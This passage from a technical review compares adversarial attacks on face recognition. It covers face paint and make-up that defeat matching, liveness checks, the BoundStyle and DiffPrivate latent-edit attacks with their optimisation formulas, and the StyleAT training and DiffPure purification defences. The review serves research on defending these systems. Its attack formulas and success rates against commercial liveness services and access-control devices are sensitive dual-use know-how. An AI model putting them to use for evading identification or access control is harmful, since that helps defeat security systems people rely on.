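The chevrons prevented recognition about 74% of the time in generated images but only 20% of the time on real faces. This gap was largest for some of the larger models, such as IResNet100, which recognised 12% of the generated chevron faces and 95% of the real ones. Random paint on real faces prevented recognition 5% of the time, so the optimised design added about 15 points.

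Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that generated images overstate an attack's success but usually rank patterns correctly. Three patterns are too few to establish this. The chevrons' lead over the stripes also shrank from 43 points to less than 3, and on three of the ten models the stripes worked slightly better.

Transfer was also uneven on real faces. The chevrons worked far better on the two FaceNet models than on TransFace, the transformer that served as their surrogate.

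### Why the gap differs between trials

Guetta and colleagues found no comparable drop in effectiveness when a make-up artist applied their digital designs to 20 participants. In the digital test, the optimised make-up had defeated the face recognition model every time. When participants wore it, the recognition system identified them in 1.22% of the frames in which it detected a face, compared with 33.73% for random make-up.

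The two studies differ most in how well their systems recognised bare faces. Guetta and colleagues' system identified them in only 47.57% of frames, so a modest fall in similarity could prevent most of the remaining matches. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took sharp, evenly lit photographs of each person on a single day, and their models recognised 99.5% of bare faces, with similarity scores well above the match threshold. Face paint lowered those scores considerably, but often not below the threshold.

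The same margin probably explains part of the gap within the face-paint study. Its generated images came from LFW, where photographs of one person vary in age, lighting and quality, so their similarity is lower even before the attack. The fall from 74% to 20% therefore reflects both the loss from real paint and cameras and an easier recognition task. Researchers could separate the two effects by digitally adding the pattern to the bare-faced photographs of the same 20 people and comparing the results with the painted photographs.

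The design of the make-up also matters. Guetta and colleagues tailored it to each participant, while everyone in the face-paint trial wore the same patterns. In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue for standard physical tests because differences in lighting, distance, angle and background make published results hard to compare. Any such standard should include the bare-faced recognition rate.

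### Presentation attack detection

The live-person check that rejected most of GenAP's images is a form of presentation attack detection, also called anti-spoofing or liveness detection. It distinguishes a live, uncovered face from a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Some detectors look for unnatural texture or noise in an ordinary image. Others look for blinking, prompt the user to move, or use depth and infrared sensors. Making a detector stricter usually means that it wrongly accepts fewer attacks but wrongly rejects more genuine users.

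A flat patch can be detected by its depth or its appearance in infrared, so Yang and colleagues gave their mask the shape of a face. Of the seven earlier physical attacks they list, only Face3DAdv had been tested against commercial detectors.

Four commercial anti-spoofing services accepted AT3D's images for 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 pairs. Yang and colleagues then tested the attack on two phones and two access-control devices, which combine recognition with liveness checks and several sensors. It succeeded for 23 of 50 pairs on one device and for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 on the others. Overall, 39 of 80 attempts (49%) succeeded, well below the 82 to 96% acceptance rates of the separate anti-spoofing services. The tests don't show whether recognition, the extra sensors or a stricter threshold stopped the remaining attempts. With only ten pairs on each of the last three devices, the spread from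 3 to 7 could be due to chance.

More recent detectors also have weaknesses. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) report that three of them accepted about 80 to 96% of attack frames. However, the same detectors also accepted 90 to 95% of frames without the attack, and all the frames showed faces refilmed from a screen rather than live people.

Yin and colleagues did not test Adv-Makeup against presentation attack detection. It would probably pass more easily than a mask, because eye shadow leaves the skin, depth and movement of a live face almost unchanged, and a detector that rejected eye shadow would also reject many ordinary users.

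Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not test their face paint either. Several participants said that their phones would not unlock while they wore it. The researchers attribute this to a strict matching threshold, but a liveness check could also have caused it. Liveness checks matter less for dodging, because a person avoiding identification by a surveillance camera gains nothing from being accepted as a live user.

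## Training recognition models against latent edits: StyleAT

Presentation attack detection looks for masks and screens in front of a camera, so it can't help when someone uploads an edited image file. The recognition model then has to identify the person despite the edit. Training the model on pixel noise seems to help little, since Adv-Attribute and SemanticAdv both misled models trained this way. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained models on latent edits instead. Their defence, StyleAT, needs tens of thousands of edited faces for each pass through the training data, so they also developed a fast dodging attack, BoundStyle, to produce them.

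### BoundStyle: a search inside a ball

BoundStyle first inverts the photograph to find its code $l$ in StyleGAN3, a later version of the face generator. It then uses pivotal tuning to adjust the generator's weights so that edits are more likely to preserve the person's likeness.

The attack then looks for a shift $\delta$ of the code that makes the edited face as dissimilar as possible, to the recognition model, from an enrolled photograph $x_e$ of the same person:

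$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \beta}\ \cos\big(f(C(G(l+\delta))),\ f(C(x_e))\big)$$

Here $C$ crops and aligns the face, so the optimisation includes a step that many attacks skip. The edited code must stay within a ball around the original code, with the budget $\beta$ as its radius.

The search starts at a random point in the ball. With $g$ as the gradient of the similarity, each iteration is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}, \qquad \text{then}\quad \delta \leftarrow \beta\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\quad\text{if}\ \|\delta\|_2 > \beta$$

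Dividing the gradient by its largest entry makes the code entry that changes most move by exactly $\alpha$. For example, suppose the code has only two entries, the shift is $(0, 1)$, the gradient is $(0.2, -0.2)$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 3. The step leads to $(-3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the projection shortens this to $(-1.8, 2.4)$, with length 3.

Shapira and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, so every step is at least as long as the radius. Most steps therefore overshoot the ball and end on its surface, which may be why a few iterations cause most of the drop in accuracy. With $\beta = 3$, three iterations lowered a ResNet-152 model's accuracy on LFW from 99.1% to 51.2%. Thirty iterations, the standard setting, lowered it to 39.5%, and fifty to 38.8%.

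An earlier StyleGAN attack, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2023), allowed shifts only along the directions of chosen attributes, with a separate limit for each. BoundStyle limits only the length of the shift. Shapira and colleagues extracted the main directions that the attack had used and, judging by eye from five images per direction, identified them as ageing, lighting combined with nose shape, a younger look, head pose and face width. Lighting and pose are unrelated to identity, but nose shape and face width help people tell one person from another.

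### DiffPrivate, the comparison attack

*DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) is a photo-protection method with two versions. One edits a named attribute, such as a smile, in the code of a diffusion autoencoder. The other changes a Stable Diffusion latent, and its description matches the attack that Shapira and colleagues tested. Like Salar and colleagues' method, it first learns embeddings that let the denoiser reproduce the photograph, then optimises the latent. Shapira and colleagues added a limit, from 1 to 6, on the length of the latent change.

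BoundStyle took 8.3 seconds per image and DiffPrivate took 79.1 on the same graphics processor. The BoundStyle figure probably excludes inversion and pivotal tuning, which took nine days of processor time for the 52,269 pairs of training photographs. That is 15 seconds per image if only one photograph in each pair needed these steps, or 7 if both did. An attacker would have to add this time for each new photograph, but training can reuse the same latent codes in every pass.

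### Whether people still recognise the edited faces

Shapira and colleagues tested whether viewers thought an edited face still showed the same person, which the attribute-editing studies had not done. Each of the 181 participants judged 30 pairs of photographs, drawn from LFW and VGG-Face, another public set of celebrity photographs, as "same" or "different". Twenty pairs showed one person, with one photograph unaltered and the other either unaltered or edited. The other ten showed two people. The table gives the share of edited pairs that viewers judged correctly, with 95% confidence intervals, alongside the ResNet-152 model's results under a white-box attack.

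| Attack and budget | Viewers (%) | ResNet, LFW (%) | ResNet, VGG-Face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8 (59.5–70.1) | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3 (51.5–63.1) | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2 (41.8–54.6) | 70.8 | 59.6 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2 (27.5–39.3) | 39.5 | 34.6 |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8 (64.2–75.5) | 98.6 | 67.7 |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2 (60.9–73.1) | 93.5 | 51.0 |
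| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9 (49.0–60.8) | 71.8 | 30.3 |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 54.5 (48.7–60.2) | 41.7 | 22.6 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0 (41.1–53.0) | 33.8 | 17.4 |

Viewers judged about 85% of unaltered pairs correctly, so even the smallest BoundStyle budget lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. At the largest budget, they judged two thirds of the edited faces to be someone else. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest budgets as stress tests rather than realistic attacks. The participants were a convenience sample, and friends of the person in the photograph would probably do better.

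The model recognised faces at least as well as the viewers did at every BoundStyle budget. At $\beta = 3$, the edit had changed the person's apparent identity for most viewers too, so the model's failures there are hard to count as errors specific to machines. Machine error is clearer at DiffPrivate's largest budgets, 5 and 6, where viewers recognised more of the faces than the model did on both datasets.

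### The transferability score

Shapira and colleagues computed each attack on one of seven recognition models and tested it on the other six. They summarise the results with a score that compares success on unseen models with success on the surrogate. If $q_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of an attack computed on model $i$, the score for surrogate $i$ is its average success on the six other models divided by its success on the surrogate:

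$$T_i = \frac{\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij}}{q_{ii}}$$

The overall score $T$ is the average over all seven surrogates. An attack that succeeds for 60% of pairs on its surrogate and for an average of 45% on the other models scores 0.75.

| Attack | $T$ on LFW | $T$ on VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| DiffPrivate | 0.43 | 0.68 |

DiffPrivate transferred especially badly between different types of network. SwinT, a vision transformer, recognised 49% of LFW faces when the attack targeted it directly, but 90 to 97% when the surrogate was a convolutional network.

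The score is a ratio, so a weak attack can have a high one. Multiplying each attack's average white-box success by its score gives a rough estimate of its success on unseen models. On LFW, the estimates are about 41% for BoundStyle and 28% for DiffPrivate. On VGG-Face, they are about 54% and 57%, so DiffPrivate misled unseen models about as often as BoundStyle despite its lower score.

BoundStyle's high score comes from the largest budgets, where most viewers no longer saw the same person. If an edit makes someone look like a different person, any good recognition model should reject the match, so the attack will appear to transfer even if the models share no weakness.

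Shapira and colleagues tested whether DiffPrivate scored low because it overfits to its surrogate. They ran it for 20 to 70 iterations on LFW, and fewer iterations did not help, since the score was highest at 70. They conclude that the gap reflects inherent differences between the attacks. But for this test they also turned off early stopping, which normally ends the attack once it has misled the surrogate. The score at 70 iterations was then 0.61 instead of 0.43, though they caution against comparing the two set-ups directly. Stopping at the surrogate's threshold may still account for much of the gap, as it did when Qiu and colleagues gave SemanticAdv a wider margin.

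Le and Carlsson reported much better transfer. They ran DiffPrivate on FaceNet until MobileFace also rejected the match, or for at most 250 iterations. This prevented a match on three unseen models for 87 to 99% of photographs. They did not limit the length of the change, and they used a FAR of 0.001 instead of 0.01, which makes dodging easier.

### Pixel noise inside a latent edit

DiffPrivate changes a latent code, yet part of its effect seems to come from faint pixel noise. Shapira and colleagues give three pieces of evidence, beginning with a frequency analysis. They took the difference $d$ between the edited and original images, split it into patterns of different fineness with a Fourier transform, and measured how much of its energy lies beyond a radius $r$:

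$$E(r) = \frac{\sum_{|k|>r}|\hat d(k)|^2}{\sum_{k}|\hat d(k)|^2}$$

A larger radius corresponds to finer patterns. More than 90% of the energy of BoundStyle's changes lay within a radius of about 15, or patterns that repeat up to about 15 times across the picture. For DiffPrivate, the radius was about 30. This difference alone is weak evidence, because new beard stubble is also fine detail, and the measurement doesn't show which part of the change misleads the model.

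JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters remove fine detail but leave a person's age and pose intact. When Shapira and colleagues applied these filters to the finished images, the ResNet model's accuracy rose by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate but by at most 6 against BoundStyle.

In the third test, adding pixel noise to StyleAT's training raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by 7 to 9 points at the three largest budgets. Accuracy against BoundStyle changed by -1.2 to +0.9 points.

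In Le and Carlsson's own tests with six different filters, however, DiffPrivate still protected 92 to 98% of CelebA-HQ photographs. Their attack had no limit on how much it could change a photograph, so it may have altered the face enough to prevent a match even after the filters had removed the noise.

A latent edit therefore does not necessarily make a semantic change, such as one of age, pose or expression. Le and Carlsson set out to make images with "hidden features that do not match their visual representation". Because a Stable Diffusion latent keeps the image's layout, small changes to neighbouring cells can probably produce fine texture almost anywhere, which is harder to do with a StyleGAN code. Adv-Diffusion and DiffAIM also change diffusion latents, and the same three tests would show how much of their success depends on noise. A recognition model trained on DiffPrivate images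 as a defence might learn to resist the noise but remain vulnerable to changes of age or pose.

### How StyleAT trains a model

Training on latent edits alone would instead leave a model vulnerable to pixel noise. Lin, Lau and colleagues showed this in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) for a network that sorts photographs into ten general categories. They trained it on pixel noise, on shifts of a StyleGAN code, or on both, then tested it against stronger versions of the two attacks.

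| Training | Unaltered images (%) | Pixel noise (%) | Latent shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Pixel noise | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Latent shifts | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

StyleAT applies the same combination to face recognition. It fine-tunes an existing model on pairs of photographs of the same person, using three versions of one photograph in each pair. The first is unaltered, the second is edited by BoundStyle with three iterations and a budget of 3, and the third adds pixel noise of up to 24 out of 255 to the latent edit, because some attacks combine the two. The short attacks limit the computation needed for training, and earlier work on pixel noise had shown that training on a weak, fast attack can protect against stronger ones.

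For each version, StyleAT computes a triplet loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(f(n), f(a)) - \cos(f(p), f(a)) + \mu\big)$$

Here $a$ is the version in question, $p$ is the other photograph of the same person, and $n$ is a photograph of someone else. The loss is zero only if $a$ is more similar to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin $\mu$. For example, if an edited face has a similarity of 0.35 to $p$ and 0.30 to $n$, and $\mu = 0.2$, the loss is 0.15. Training then pulls the edited face towards $p$ and away from $n$. For $n$, StyleAT picks the stranger in the current batch who looks most similar to $a$ after the edit.

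The total loss is a weighted sum of the three:

$$L_{total} = \lambda_1 L_{clean} + \lambda_2 L_{latent} + \lambda_3 L_{pixel}$$

The weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for the ResNet model, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG, the other model that Shapira and colleagues hardened.

### Training on occlusions as an alternative

Shapira and colleagues compared StyleAT with Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) introduced DOA to counter attacks such as printed glasses and stickers. DOA slides a grey rectangle over each training image to find the position that most increases the model's error. It then fills the rectangle with adversarial noise and trains the model to classify the image correctly. In the face tests, the rectangle covered about 10% of the image.

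Wu and colleagues tested this digitally on a network that told ten people apart. Their best network trained on ordinary pixel noise recognised fewer than 40% of faces with strongly optimised glasses frames, while networks trained with DOA recognised far more. DOA also worked well against patches that covered 20% of the image, although it trains on rectangles rather than on glasses or any particular patch.

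### Results against attackers with full access

In the main test of StyleAT, the attacker has full access to the hardened model. Shapira and colleagues used 372 pairs, 216 from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, and set the thresholds for a FAR of 0.01 on unaltered LFW pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that the ResNet model still matched.

| Dataset, attack and budget | Undefended (%) | DOA (%) | StyleAT (%) |
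|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, unaltered | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| LFW, BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 84.3 |
| LFW, BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 50.7 |
| LFW, DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| LFW, DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8 | 42.6 | 47.2 |
| VGG-Face, unaltered | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle, 2 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle, 3 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| VGG-Face, DiffPrivate, 4 | 30.3 | 38.1 | 41.9 |
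| VGG-Face, DiffPrivate, 6 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 18.1 |

On LFW, StyleAT raised accuracy by 11.2 points against BoundStyle at the largest budget and by 13.4 points against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. Unlike much adversarial training, it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The gain was also clear at smaller budgets, where viewers recognised more of the faces. At a BoundStyle budget of 1.5, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 91.7%.

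The gains on VGG-Face were smaller. At the largest budgets, the gain was 0.7 points, which is one extra pair out of 156. The confidence intervals for StyleAT and the undefended model overlapped at every budget on this dataset, though the estimates almost always favoured StyleAT. On LFW, the intervals did not overlap for BoundStyle budgets of 1.5 or more, or for DiffPrivate budgets of 4 or more.

Most of the protection against large DiffPrivate edits came from the pixel noise in training. Training on only clean and latent-edited images raised accuracy at a budget of 6 from 33.8% to 38.0%, and adding pixel noise raised it to 47.2%. DOA, which uses no latent edits, did about as well as StyleAT against DiffPrivate on LFW, with overlapping confidence intervals. StyleAT's success against this unseen attack is therefore only weak evidence that training on one kind of semantic edit protects against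 others.

StyleAT's gains against BoundStyle came from its latent edits. DOA, which Shapira and colleagues treat as a stand-in for training on pixel noise alone, lowered accuracy at most budgets, by up to 6 points on RepVGG. But DOA confines the noise to a rectangle, so a run with StyleAT's pixel noise and no latent edits would be a better control.

Even after this training, a BoundStyle attacker with full access prevented about half of the matches on LFW at the largest budget. Shapira and colleagues also do not prove that the model will resist every edit within a given radius, though they suggest that randomised smoothing in the latent space might provide such a guarantee.

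### Attackers who do not know about the defence

StyleAT did better when the attacker computed the edits on the undefended model. It raised accuracy over that model's by up to 33.3 points against BoundStyle and 50.9 against DiffPrivate, although the paper's introduction gives lower maximums of 28.6 and 46.3. Against DiffPrivate at its largest budget, RepVGG's accuracy on LFW was 38.0% without a defence, 69.9% with the best filter and 88.9% with StyleAT.

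Part of this gain would appear without any hardening. The attacker optimised the images against the model's original parameters, which StyleAT then changed, so the test also measures how poorly the attack transfers. Based on DiffPrivate's average transferability score, switching to another ordinary model would raise accuracy from 38% to roughly 73%. Fine-tuning the same model on unaltered photographs and testing it on the same images would show how much StyleAT adds beyond the effect of changing the parameters.

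### Filters and DiffPure

Filters need no retraining, but they only help against changes they can remove. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, a more elaborate defence of the same kind. It adds noise to the incoming image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and small adversarial changes before recognition. There must be enough noise to disrupt the attack, but not so much that it erases the content of the picture.

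Nie and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the original $x$. In simplified form, with high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|x' - x\| + B(t)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $B(t)$ grows with the amount of added noise. If the attack changed the image only slightly, the purified image has to stay fairly close to the original. If the attack aged the face or turned the head, the first term is large and the bound promises little. An aged face is also a plausible face, so the diffusion model has nothing to correct.

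Shapira and colleagues' results fit this explanation. DiffPure raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points, more than any simple filter at moderate and large budgets, but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6 points. The harm may come from the purification itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images and rarely restore the original. BoundStyle has already made the face less like its owner, so purification can reduce the likeness further.

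Le and Carlsson found a similar contrast when they purified CelebA-HQ photographs with DiffPure. The share that DiffPrivate protected fell to 35%, while StyleAdv, their earlier StyleGAN attack, still protected 60%.

All the tests of filters and DiffPure in the StyleAT paper assume an attacker who doesn't know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attackers who do know about the defence, using AI agents that read web pages. When the attacker optimised the image with the filter in mind, the agent's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with random noise. Randomness in diffusion purification can also disrupt the gradients used to test it, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this may give a false sense of robustness. The gains from filters and DiffPure against DiffPrivate are therefore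 probably upper limits.

A system could also try to detect and reject generated images. Shapira and colleagues consider this a useful extra layer of defense, but a detector doesn't identify the person in the picture, and rejecting every edited photograph would turn away people who had only used a beauty filter.

### Training cost and untested attacks

StyleAT takes a lot of computing time to set up. Inversion and tuning took nine days of processor time, each training run took about four days on eight graphics processors, and Shapira and colleagues needed several runs to choose the settings.

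The StyleAT experiments used only digital images, so the results don't show whether a hardened model would resist make-up, masks or printed patches. BoundStyle uses the same generator in testing as in training, and DiffPrivate was the only attack built on a different generator. Adv-Attribute, Adv-Diffusion and newer photo-protection methods such as GIFT remain untested.

The tests also covered dodging but not impersonation, which StyleAT could conceivably make easier. Training with a budget of 3 teaches the model to match faces that most viewers took for different people, including faces with a changed nose or width. A model that learns to ignore such differences might more readily accept an edited face as someone else. Setting the threshold on unaltered pairs controls the FAR for ordinary photographs, but not for images that an attacker has edited to resemble a chosen person.
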